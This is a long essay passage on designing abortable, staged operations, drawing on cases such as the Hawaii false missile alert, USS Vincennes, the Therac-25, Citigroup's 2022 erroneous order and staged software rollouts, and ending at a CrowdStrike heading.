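| Aiming takes two seconds longer than usual but stays within its limit | Nothing new |
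| The timeout makes an unused weapon safe | A steady indicator changes from "armed" to "safe", without a sound |
| The pilot presses "fire" after the timeout | An immediate message that the weapon is safe |
| The timeout sends "make safe" but the relay stays closed | An immediate warning that the weapon is still live |

The quiet indicator works because the pilot can look at it when convenient. A message the pilot had to acknowledge would distract from flying, even though the weapon has already become safer.

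### Aborting twice

An abort is a sequence that an operator may start, stop and start again. During a simulation of the Space Shuttle's software, astronauts began to abort the mission, then cancelled the abort. On the next orbit they decided to abort after all, and the program went into an infinite loop. According to Jaffe and Leveson, the designers had apparently not expected anyone to want to abort twice on the same flight.

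Their account does not identify the line of code at fault, but this kind of error is easy to make. For example, a program might set an "abort started" marker when the crew aborts, and block any new abort while the marker is set. If cancelling stops the abort but doesn't clear the marker, everything looks normal until the crew tries to abort again and the abort doesn't start.

The astronauts behaved reasonably. They received new information, changed the plan, and then received more information. Incremental control is supposed to let operators change plans in this way, so testers should include sequences such as abort, cancel, abort. They should also try an abort at each step, a second abort command while the first is still running, and a cancellation that arrives just as the abort finishes.

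Aborts deserve a larger share of testing than their rare use suggests. Leveson states that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change between operating modes, and an abort is nearly always one of these. Operators also use the abort function less than any other part of a program, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years.

### When stopping is the greater danger

Early in a take-off, pilots can abort by closing the throttles and braking, but later there is not enough runway left to stop. Pilots therefore calculate a decision speed, called *V1*, before each take-off. It is the highest speed at which they can take the first action to stop and still remain on the runway. It is also high enough that if an engine fails around that speed, the aircraft can continue the take-off and climb on the remaining engines.

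A simplified example shows where the limit for stopping comes from. Let the runway be 2,500 metres long, and let the aircraft accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². When a fault appears at speed *v*, the pilots need 2 seconds to react, during which the speed stays constant. The total distance is then:

v²/(2 × 2) + 2v + v²/(2 × 3) = 5v²/12 + 2v

Setting this equal to 2,500 metres gives a speed of about 75 m/s, or 146 knots.

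| Speed when the fault appears | Accelerating | Reacting | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s | 400 m | 80 m | 267 m | 747 m |
| 60 m/s | 900 m | 120 m | 600 m | 1,620 m |
| 75 m/s | 1,406 m | 150 m | 938 m | 2,494 m |
| 80 m/s | 1,600 m | 160 m | 1,067 m | 2,827 m |

The aircraft accelerates from 75 to 80 m/s in only 2.5 seconds, but in that time the distance it needs to stop grows by about 330 metres. Pilots who reject the take-off at 80 m/s will leave the end of the runway at about 44 m/s, or 160 kilometres an hour. If the fault does not affect the aircraft's ability to fly, they would probably have been in the air a few seconds later had they continued.

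The limit falls to about 73 m/s if the aircraft keeps accelerating while the pilots react, and to about 69 m/s if the runway is wet and braking drops to 2 m/s². A crew that uses the dry-runway limit on a wet runway may abort too late to stop before the runway ends.

V1 also has to be high enough for the aircraft to continue the takeoff after an engine failure. With a heavy aircraft on a short runway, the lowest speed at which it can continue could be higher than the highest speed at which it can stop. Between those speeds, the crew could neither stop nor take off safely. Operators avoid this by reducing the weight or using a longer runway. Any sequence with an irreversible step needs a similar check that the controller can always either return or go on.

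Because stopping becomes more dangerous with speed, airlines commonly tell pilots to stop for fewer problems as they accelerate. Below about 80 or 100 knots, they may stop for almost any warning. Above that, they stop only for serious problems such as an engine failure, a fire or real doubt that the aircraft will fly. After V1, they continue unless the aircraft clearly cannot fly. The pilots make the important decision before take-off, when they have time to think.

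Figures on rejected take-offs support this practice. The *Takeoff Safety Training Aid*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry produced in the early 1990s, found that crews of Western-built jets rejected about one take-off in 3,000. About three-quarters of these rejections began at 80 knots or less, and only about 2 per cent began above 120 knots. In about one take-off in 3 million, the crew rejected the take-off and the aircraft ran off the runway.

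These figures imply that crews rejected about one take-off in 150,000 at speeds above 120 knots. If nearly all the overruns came from that group, about one high-speed rejection in 20 ended off the runway, a high rate for an action meant to prevent accidents. In more than half of the overruns, the crew began to stop after V1. Only about a quarter of the overruns involved any loss of engine thrust.

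According to the training aid, the aircraft could have continued and landed safely in about 55 per cent of these cases. The investigators had days to reach that judgment, whereas the crew had perhaps two seconds and little information beyond a loud bang. Pilots cannot assess an unfamiliar fault that quickly, which supports having a firm rule.

The fault that prompts an abort can also damage the equipment needed to carry it out, as happened in Columbia, South Carolina, in 2008. Tyres on a Learjet 60 burst during take-off, and the captain aborted after V1. Debris had damaged sensors that detected whether the aircraft was on the ground, so the thrust reversers closed and the engines pushed the aircraft forwards. It ran off the runway, and four of the six people on board died. Designers should therefore allow for possible damage to the brakes, reversers or sensors when they budget time or distance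 for an abort.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency held a missile drill during a shift change. At 8:07 a.m., although there was no missile, an officer sent a real alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile and, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, included the sentence "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

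Before sending the alert, the officer had to answer a confirmation prompt. It read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", according to the *Preliminary Report* (2018) of the FCC, the US communications regulator. The software used the same words for tests and real alerts, so the officer could not tell from the prompt which kind was about to go out.

The prompt also provided no evidence about the missile. Next TV's *FCC*, a news report on the preliminary findings, said it was unclear whether the officer had mistaken the drill for an attack or had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. The final report concluded that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Someone who believed that would answer "yes" to the prompt however carefully they thought about it. Colleagues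 who heard the same recorded drill message understood that it was an exercise, so asking one of them would have been a much better check.

The agency discovered its error almost at once. The main events after the alert were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone receives it |
| 8:09–8:10 | The agency tells the governor, the military command and the Honolulu police that there is no missile |
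| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff choose the type of emergency message to use for a correction |
| 8:31 | A supervisor begins to prepare the message |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out through the alert system |

At 8:12 the agency sent a cancellation instructing broadcasters and phone companies to stop repeating the alert. This did not remove the alert from phones that had already received it, or inform their owners that it was false. The agency had cancelled the transmissions that had not yet happened, but for people who had already read the alert it needed a compensating action, which had to be a second message correcting the first.

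The FCC attributed the false alert to human error and inadequate safeguards, and noted that the correction took 38 minutes even though staff realised the mistake very quickly. Staff chose a message type 20 minutes after the alert, a supervisor began preparing the message 4 minutes later, and it went out 14 minutes after that. The agency that issued the alert had no plan for correcting a false one and no message ready to send. Staff also consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national system that carried the alert, about using that type of message.

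Other channels carried the correction sooner but reached fewer people. The social media post came 13 minutes after the alert, and NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* adds that officials also used the news media before the alert system carried the correction. These messages reached people who happened to be watching, but the false alert had sounded on phones across the state. A missile from North Korea would have taken roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so anyone who relied on official alerts got the correction after a missile would have hit.

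The state's investigation attributed both the false alert and the slow correction to poor management controls, software design and human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, found that FEMA recommended functions for previewing and cancelling alerts but did not require them in the software that local agencies bought. An agency could therefore buy a system that sent alerts to a whole state but had no dependable way to withdraw one.

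Afterwards, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), the agency suspended its drills and required two people to activate or verify both tests and real missile alerts. It also introduced a faster way to cancel an alert and prepared a correction message. The second person makes a false alert less likely, especially if they heard the original warning independently. Faster cancellation helps only people whose phones have not yet received the alert. For everyone else, the prepared message is the most useful change. With such a message ready at 8:10, when it was already telling the police that there was no missile, the agency could have corrected the alert within about five minutes.

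## When operators carry out the steps without checking

An operator who has practised with the missile launcher 500 times no longer decides separately to arm, aim and fire. Finishing one movement has become the cue for the next, so the operator presses "fire" because "aim" is done. The software accepts the commands because they arrive in the right order, but the operator has not checked that the aim is correct. If the target display takes 2 seconds to refresh, a beginner who waits 5 seconds before pressing "fire" has time to read it, but an expert who presses it after 1.2 seconds cannot have seen the new picture.

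Designers sometimes make this worse by saving operators time. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), operators originally had to enter the treatment settings twice, once in the treatment room and once at the console, so that the computer could compare them. Operators complained that this took too long, so the manufacturer let them copy the first set by quickly pressing the return key repeatedly, which meant the computer was comparing the settings with a copy of themselves. The machine also paused so often for minor faults that pressing "P" to proceed became routine. In Texas in 1986, an operator pressed it after an unexplained error message, and the patient received a second overdose.

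Checking can disappear for at least three reasons, which need different remedies:

- **Habituation.** The operator has seen a signal so often that they stop looking at it.
- **Plan continuation.** The operator looks, but sticks to the plan despite evidence against it.
- **A primed check.** A second person looks at the evidence after hearing what the answer should be.

### Habituation

Leveson describes something like habituation in airline pilots. Pilots of conventional aircraft learn to scan a fixed set of instruments repeatedly. Some pilots of the more automated Airbus A320 told researchers that they no longer did this, and instead looked where they expected the automation to change something. They could leave a value unread for a long time if they expected it to stay the same. This saves effort, but pilots' false assumptions are often about the values they expect to stay the same.

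In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on habituation in which participants repeatedly dismissed the same computer dialog before the researchers changed its text. The share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after a few. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues found in brain scans that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning. Both studies show that attention can fade quickly, but their tasks were artificial and had little at stake, so they don't show how much it would fade in a launch crew.

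People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that browsers had shown to real users. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about website certificates. One probable reason is that certificate warnings were often false alarms.

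Operators have a good reason to stop reading a prompt that almost never matters. If one command in 1,000 is wrong and the software requires confirmation for every command, "yes" is the right answer 999 times. If the software can limit its prompts to 20 unusual commands that include the wrong one, the operator has 20 prompts to read instead of 1,000, and one in 20 matters.

Operators may also check less when the information takes work to reach. *Analysis and Synthesis of a Subsystem of the Manual Control Loop* (Tyapchenko, 2013) compared control panels for the Soviet Soyuz spacecraft. On one, cosmonauts pressed one button to select a system and another to give it a command, but they could see the indicator lights only for the selected system. A second used the same two-step commands but showed the lights for every system at once.

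The panel that hid most of the lights increased the operators' load by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 during checking runs, and by a factor of 2 to 3 while the spacecraft was running automatically. Both panels used two-stage commands, so the difference doesn't measure how much work splitting a command adds, but it does suggest that hiding the feedback adds a lot. About 61 per cent of the operations on one of the hidden-light panels consisted of stepping through the systems to see what had changed.

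Cosmonauts who had trained longer on this panel checked equipment status less often. Tyapchenko interprets this as growing trust in the panel, but carelessness would produce the same numbers. He gives no sample size, so the figures work better as an illustration than as an estimate for other equipment.

### Sticking to the plan

An operator caught in plan continuation may read every display and still not understand what the displays show. Leveson first discusses *cognitive fixation*. A controller who doesn't know what is wrong has to form a provisional explanation, which guides what information they look for. They may then give too much weight to evidence for that explanation and too little to evidence against it. But a controller who adopts a new explanation with every alarm does no better, because they never develop a coherent picture. Often it is clear only in hindsight whether the controller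 should have changed their mind.

Plan continuation is the related tendency to stick with a plan after the situation has changed. According to research that Leveson summarises, early evidence for a plan is usually strong and clear, while later evidence against it tends to be weaker and more ambiguous. Conditions may also get worse gradually. Suppose a landing aircraft should be no more than 10 knots above its target speed, and four successive readings are 4, 7, 10 and 13 knots above it. A pilot who compares each reading with the one before sees only a 3-knot change each time, even as the aircraft passes the limit. Stress and fatigue make it harder to consider an alternative, and so does having more to lose by abandoning the plan.

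Landings provide unusually good data on how often crews abandon a plan. Airlines set limits on speed, position, rate of descent and other conditions that an aircraft must meet by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet (about 300 or 150 metres). An approach that doesn't meet these limits is *unstable*, and airline policy usually requires the crew to *go around*, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. In a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) state that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 per cent of these to landing. If 4 per cent of 100,000 approaches were unstable and crews continued 97 per cent of the unstable ones, they would abandon only 120 out of 4,000.

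To find out why, the Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project. It asked each to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach they had continued. It randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to recall one or the other, which reduces the chance that the comparison reflects only two different kinds of pilot. The table gives some results for these pilots.

| Measure | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
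|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confident in their ability to go around (out of 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Thought afterwards that they should have decided differently (out of 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Felt that company pressure to land influenced them (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Reported a contaminated runway, such as a wet or icy one | 12% | 6% |

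The pilots who continued the approach mostly remembered the situation as manageable. They did not generally blame company pressure or doubt their ability to go around. Most of their landings were normal, and habituation may also contribute, because a pilot can easily conclude from an uneventful landing that the limit is too strict.

The survey has two weaknesses. The researchers randomly assigned which event each pilot recalled, but not what the pilot had done at the time, so going around may itself have led pilots to remember the approach as riskier. The two groups were also very unequal, at 16 and 36 per cent of the whole sample. Either the researchers deliberately assigned more pilots to one group or many pilots dropped out of the other, and such dropout would make the comparison less reliable.

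Continuing the approach was sometimes the right decision. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier, and they think some existing policies require go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

The report's estimate that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents also needs caution. It multiplies the 65 per cent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83 per cent, the share of *runway excursions* (in which an aircraft leaves the runway) that a go-around could have prevented. Excursions make up only 33 per cent of accidents, so this share supports an estimate of about 27 per cent. The report also cites an analysis in which more than 80 per cent of all approach and landing accidents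 were preventable, which would support the higher number, but it describes studies of this kind as somewhat subjective.

### A second check that repeats the first

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a child's medicine. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

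Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses followed this policy for more than 93 per cent of these doses, but only 36 checks were independent. In another 3,296, one nurse told the other something that could influence the answer, such as the dose they had calculated. For the remaining 231 doses, the check was incomplete or did not happen.

Where policy required double-checking, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check as without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This result is compatible with a useful reduction in errors, no effect or a small increase. The researchers found no benefit from primed checks, but they did not rule one out. With only 36 independent checks, they could hardly estimate the effect of independence.

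When double-checking was optional, nurses did it for about a quarter of the doses. The odds of an error in these doses were 0.71 times those in unchecked doses (0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were potentially less serious. A nurse who chooses to ask for help may have noticed something unusual and want a colleague to actually check it. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

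Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, the 3,296 primed checks took about 350 hours.

In an invented example, the first nurse makes an error in one dose out of 100. If a second nurse checks independently and catches 90 per cent of these errors, one error per 1,000 doses reaches a patient. If the second nurse is primed by hearing the answer first and catches only 10 per cent, nine errors per 1,000 doses reach patients. A hospital that records only whether both nurses signed the form can't tell the two cases apart.

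### USS *Vincennes*: every stage confirmed the same belief

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

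The official investigation, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's statements with data the ship's computers had recorded. The table draws on that comparison and on two Los Angeles Times accounts of it, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* and *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

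| Question | What the crew or the first official statement said | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Which identification code was the aircraft sending? | A military code associated with F-14s | A civilian code |
| Was it climbing or descending? | Descending towards the ship | Climbing |
| How fast was it flying? | At the speed of a fighter, over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Was it on a normal route? | Outside the civilian air corridor | Inside the corridor |

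Between detecting the aircraft and firing, the ship's crew tried to identify it, warned it by radio, told a superior commander that they intended to fire, and prepared the missiles. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The crew had several opportunities to stop, but they did not correct the mistake.

The false identification began with a single military signal. Fogarty thought it probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner. The signal gave the crew apparently strong evidence early on. A crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The investigators concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led crew members to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack they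 expected.

The radio warnings could do little to correct this belief. An attacking fighter would probably not reply, and neither would an airliner whose crew was listening to another frequency or did not realise that the warning was for them. If 95 per cent of attackers and 80 per cent of such airliners stayed silent, a captain who thought the chance of an attack was 50 per cent should have raised it only to about 54 per cent when no reply came. But a crew already expecting an attack could take the silence as confirmation.

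Consulting the superior commander did not help either, because the commander relied on what *Vincennes* reported. The check was primed, like that of a nurse who hears the dose before calculating it. Another ship, USS *Sides*, had its own information. It judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a much weaker source than the official investigation. That judgment could have been an independent check if it had reached the captain of *Vincennes* in time.

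Altitude was probably the best way to distinguish a fighter diving at a ship from an airliner climbing away from an airport. But the ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so officers had to read a number on a smaller screen or rely on what someone called out. Even a correct reading would not have shown directly whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A display of the last minute of altitude readings would have made the contradiction much easier to see.

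The captain of *Vincennes* had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. He also had reason to fear waiting, because two Iraqi missiles had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. He therefore needed a test that was both quick and informative. A final prompt asking whether he wanted to fire would have been quick but uninformative, because he would have said yes.

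### What confirmation prompts are good for

Prompts like that are still useful for slips. Leveson lists confirmation of intent as a way to give operators feedback about actions they may have taken inadvertently. If someone meant to press "test" but pressed "launch", a prompt that mentions the launch gives them the information they need to catch the mistake.

Suppose operators make ten slips and ten mistakes in 10,000 commands, and a prompt catches eight of the slips and one of the mistakes. If each prompt takes 2 seconds, preventing nine of the 20 errors easily justifies the delay. But the designer would be wrong to count the prompt as protection against mistaken beliefs, because it misses nine of the ten mistakes.

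The wording of a confirmation prompt strongly affects whether operators notice a mistake. The prompt shown before Hawaii's false missile alert used the same words for tests and real alerts. "Send a REAL missile alert to every phone in Hawaii" would have given someone who had chosen the real alert by mistake a much better chance of noticing. The confirm button should also be in a different place from the button that opened the prompt, so that an accidental double press doesn't confirm the action. If the effect is easy to reverse, an "undo" button is often better than a prompt, because it doesn't interrupt people who chose the right action.

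### Restoring the check

Designers can use fewer prompts by reserving them for commands with severe consequences or unusual features. The dialog experiment supports this because people noticed the change more often when they had seen fewer repetitions. But it doesn't show how rare a prompt must be for a professional to keep reading it. Commands that no longer have a prompt also lose its protection, so designers need a reliable way to identify the dangerous ones.

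**Fresh information.** Designers can also require the operator to use information from the latest step. For example, the operator might have to enter the target's current altitude and whether it is rising or falling, with neither filled in beforehand. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, making people interact with the relevant text lost less of its effect with repetition than delaying them did. This remedy helps more with habituation than with fixation, because a stressed operator can misread the number they are typing. Software can reduce that risk by comparing two altitude readings and displaying "climbing". Tyapchenko similarly recommended panels that signal a change in equipment status, so that operators don't have to search for it.

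A second person should check independently, forming a judgment before hearing the first person's answer. With a medicine, that means reading the prescription and calculating the dose alone. With a missile, it means using another ship's radar or an identification that the first crew did not supply. The theoretical case for independent checks is strong, but the hospital study doesn't show how much they would help, because nurses almost never did them. Hospitals that require these checks also have to give staff enough time to do them.

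Abort criteria that a crew agrees on before the approach are harder to reinterpret during it. But pilots may ignore criteria they consider unrealistic. Campbell, Zaal and colleagues tried to find criteria that pilots would accept and that wouldn't make landings less safe in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*.

In their first two simulator experiments, the researchers made pilots land from approaches with various errors in speed and position, including approaches the pilots would normally have abandoned, to measure how those landings would turn out. Landing performance was similar whether an approach was unstable at 500 feet or 300 feet, but significantly worse if it was unstable at 100 feet. The researchers therefore proposed checking the aircraft at 1,000 and 500 feet, letting the crew correct any errors, and requiring a go-around if it was still outside the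 limits at 300 feet. They also reduced the number of conditions to check, which can be as high as eight under existing policies.

A third experiment with 12 crews tested an early version of these rules. The simulator disturbed most of the approaches between 500 and 300 feet, and pilots went around in 416 of 768 runs (54 per cent). This isn't a compliance rate, because in some runs the crew could correct the disturbance in time. It is also a poor guide to ordinary flights, where crews have passengers and a schedule and don't expect a problem on nearly every approach. Waiting until 300 feet made 40 per cent of the pilots uncomfortable. The experiments provide good evidence about where to put the limit, but much less about whether airline crews would obey it.

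Some evidence suggests that high compliance is possible. A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance was close to 100 per cent, compared with 3 to 5 per cent at other airlines that tracked it. These were private statements without published data. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers set compliance targets and discuss each violation with the crew without punishing them. They also suspect that automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective measure. This is plausible because an alert doesn't depend on how manageable the pilot thinks the situation is, but too many false alerts would bring back habituation.

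Crews rarely abort a landing and go around, so they get little practice in normal work. More training could make the manoeuvre safer, and so make aborting a less risky choice. But it may do less to change whether crews decide to abort, because the pilots who continued were just as confident in their ability to go around as those who did. Rehearsing only successful launches mainly gives a crew practice at completing them. Training should therefore also include cases where a routine operation goes slightly wrong and the crew has to notice without a warning from the instructor.

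### What a reviewer can measure

Someone judging a sequence can get some of the evidence from the system's own records.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a result and the next command | Less time than it takes to update and read the display | A long pause may mean the operator was distracted |
| Share of prompts accepted | Operators also accept prompts for wrong commands | Near 100 per cent is correct if nearly every command is right |
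| Disagreements between two checkers | None in thousands of checks | The first person may rarely make errors |
| Share of warranted aborts carried out | Crews continue most of the time | The answer depends on what counts as warranted |

Average times can hide the problem. If operators take 1 second in 30 per cent of cases and 8 seconds in the rest, the average is 5.9 seconds. That seems long enough to read the display, even though they could not have read it in the 1-second cases. Reviewers should look at the fastest cases, and at whether operators slow down when the information is unusual.

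A useful measure of prompts and double-checks is the share of *wrong* commands that people stop. Real errors may be too rare to estimate this share, but reviewers can plant errors in a simulator or a drill, such as a civilian identification code on a supposed fighter. If operators catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 92 per cent. Operators should not know when to expect planted errors, since people check more carefully than usual when they are looking for a trap. Planted errors must also be impossible to confuse with real operations, as Hawaii's drill showed.

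The reviewer has to define a warranted abort before looking at the results. Blajev and Curtis note that most airline policies require a go-around when an aircraft exceeds one or more limits, whereas a US Federal Aviation Administration data-sharing programme counts an approach as unstable only when it exceeds more than two. An airline could therefore report far fewer unstable approaches from the same flights by using the programme's definition. Reviewers should also count unnecessary aborts, because a crew could reach 100 per cent compliance by going around whenever it had the slightest doubt.

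## Staged execution of market orders and software updates

A trading program can send thousands of orders before a person finishes reading the first warning, and some companies can change the settings on all their servers within seconds. Operators cannot check each step at that speed, but designers can still use incremental control if the computer does the checking. The computer takes a limited step, measures the effect, and stops if a measurement crosses a threshold.

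The threshold must be set independently of the command. If someone orders a sale 1,000 times too large, a program that compares its progress with the order will detect no error.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary made an error of this kind. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm about £62 million in total. The FCA oversees conduct in financial markets, and the PRA supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

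According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the total. The field they looked at normally multiplies the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. Showing an error message instead of a made-up price would have been much safer.

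At 08:56 the order system opened a window with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The list mixed *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, with *soft blocks*, which a trader can. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning did not give the basket's value because market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A second window then gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises how easily traders could click through the warnings, a design that encourages them to dismiss warnings out of habit.

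The order went to an algorithm that sells in portions over the day, aiming for a price close to the market's average weighted by trading volume. Traders use such algorithms to get a better price, but selling gradually also leaves time to notice a mistake.

At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader returned to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the rest at 09:10:30. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

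### What each safeguard contributed

The FCA traced the order through the firm's systems, which makes it possible to separate the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks before execution | 58 of 349 | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks and final confirmation | None | None |
| Rejection because of missing data or closed markets | 7 of 291 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension during execution | 242 of 284 | Most of $163 billion |
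| Selling in portions, then the trader's cancellation | The remaining 42 | Most of $24.6 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | None | None |

The hard blocks removed more than half the basket's value, even though the main one applied only to orders above $2 billion in a single stock. The average order was about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, but London had none. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

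The seven rejections were partly luck, since some markets were closed for a bank holiday. Citigroup's controls caused the automatic suspensions, at least 226 of which came from a limit on how fast the orders generated messages. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 per cent from its level when the order arrived, but it caught only 8 orders. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in the volatile markets of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. If a threshold loosened for an emergency has no expiry date, someone has to remember to tighten it again.

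The algorithm sold for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, at an average of about $100 million a minute. At that rate it passed the intended $58 million in 35 seconds. Selling in portions did not keep the sale to a safe size, but it was slow enough for the trader to cancel when less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion then in the system had been sold. The slow pace would have achieved little if nobody had cancelled.

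One desk responsible for watching the orders was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. A second monitoring team sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5 per cent. The basket limit matters more than the stock limit, which alone could have let through up to $73 billion if each of the 291 orders that passed the old limits had been just below it. But the basket limit is still loose, at nearly 70 times the intended sale. It would not block a trader who typed one zero too many and entered a sale of $580 million.

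Tighter limits would catch smaller errors but would also interrupt more correct orders. If a program suspends half the stocks in a basket, the firm holds a position it did not choose until somebody releases the rest. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. Sending an absurdly large test order through the whole chain to a simulated exchange would have shown which limits stopped it.

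### How a staged rollout works

Software companies divide their releases specifically to find faults. In a *staged rollout*, a company installs a change on a small share of machines and widens the release only if they stay healthy. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes one such process. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites, and it releases new versions of its software roughly like this:

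1. **First group.** The new version handles traffic from Cloudflare's own employees, followed by a small percentage of customers, starting with those who use the free service.
2. **Observation time.** The system waits before each further group. Some services need longer waits than others.
3. **Health measures.** The team that owns the service decides in advance which measurements, such as error rates, count as success or failure.
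4. **Halt.** If a measurement crosses its limit, the release stops. Teams may choose a strict limit even if it causes some false alarms.
5. **Return to the old version.** The system reinstalls the previous version automatically and can call an engineer.

The software release has two advantages over the Citigroup order. Somebody has defined a bad result in writing before the first step, and the computer can respond to one without waiting for a person to notice it.

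### How large the first group has to be

Suppose an update crashes a share *p* of all machines. If the machines are independent, the chance of at least one crash in a group of *n* is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that hits 1 machine in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a group of 1,000 machines, and a 95 per cent chance in a group of 3,000. As a rule of thumb, if a fault hits a fraction p of machines, a group needs about 3/p machines for a 95 per cent chance of showing it.

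| Machines in the group | Fault hits 1 in 100 | Fault hits 1 in 1,000 | Fault hits 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

These figures are optimistic because they count a fault as found if one machine crashes, and machines also crash for other reasons. If 2 in 1,000 crash on an ordinary day, a group of 3,000 will have about 6 crashes anyway, and the fault adds 3. The ordinary number varies by roughly 2.4 in either direction, so 9 crashes could easily be chance. The group would need about 18,000 machines for the fault to add three times the ordinary variation for a group of that size.

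The formula also assumes that the fault appears while somebody is watching. Suppose the crashes come 48 hours after the update on average, with the same chance in every hour, and the company watches for 4 hours. The chance of seeing a crash among 3,000 machines falls from 95 per cent to about 21 per cent. Watching for longer helps, and a larger group is a poor substitute.

Finally, the first group has to resemble the rest. If an update crashes only machines with an old type of disk, and no employee has one, testing on employees' machines will never find the fault, however many machines are tested. The same applies to a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as a leap day or an unusual setting. The crashes from CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update depended on a condition that no machine had met in nearly five months.

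### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

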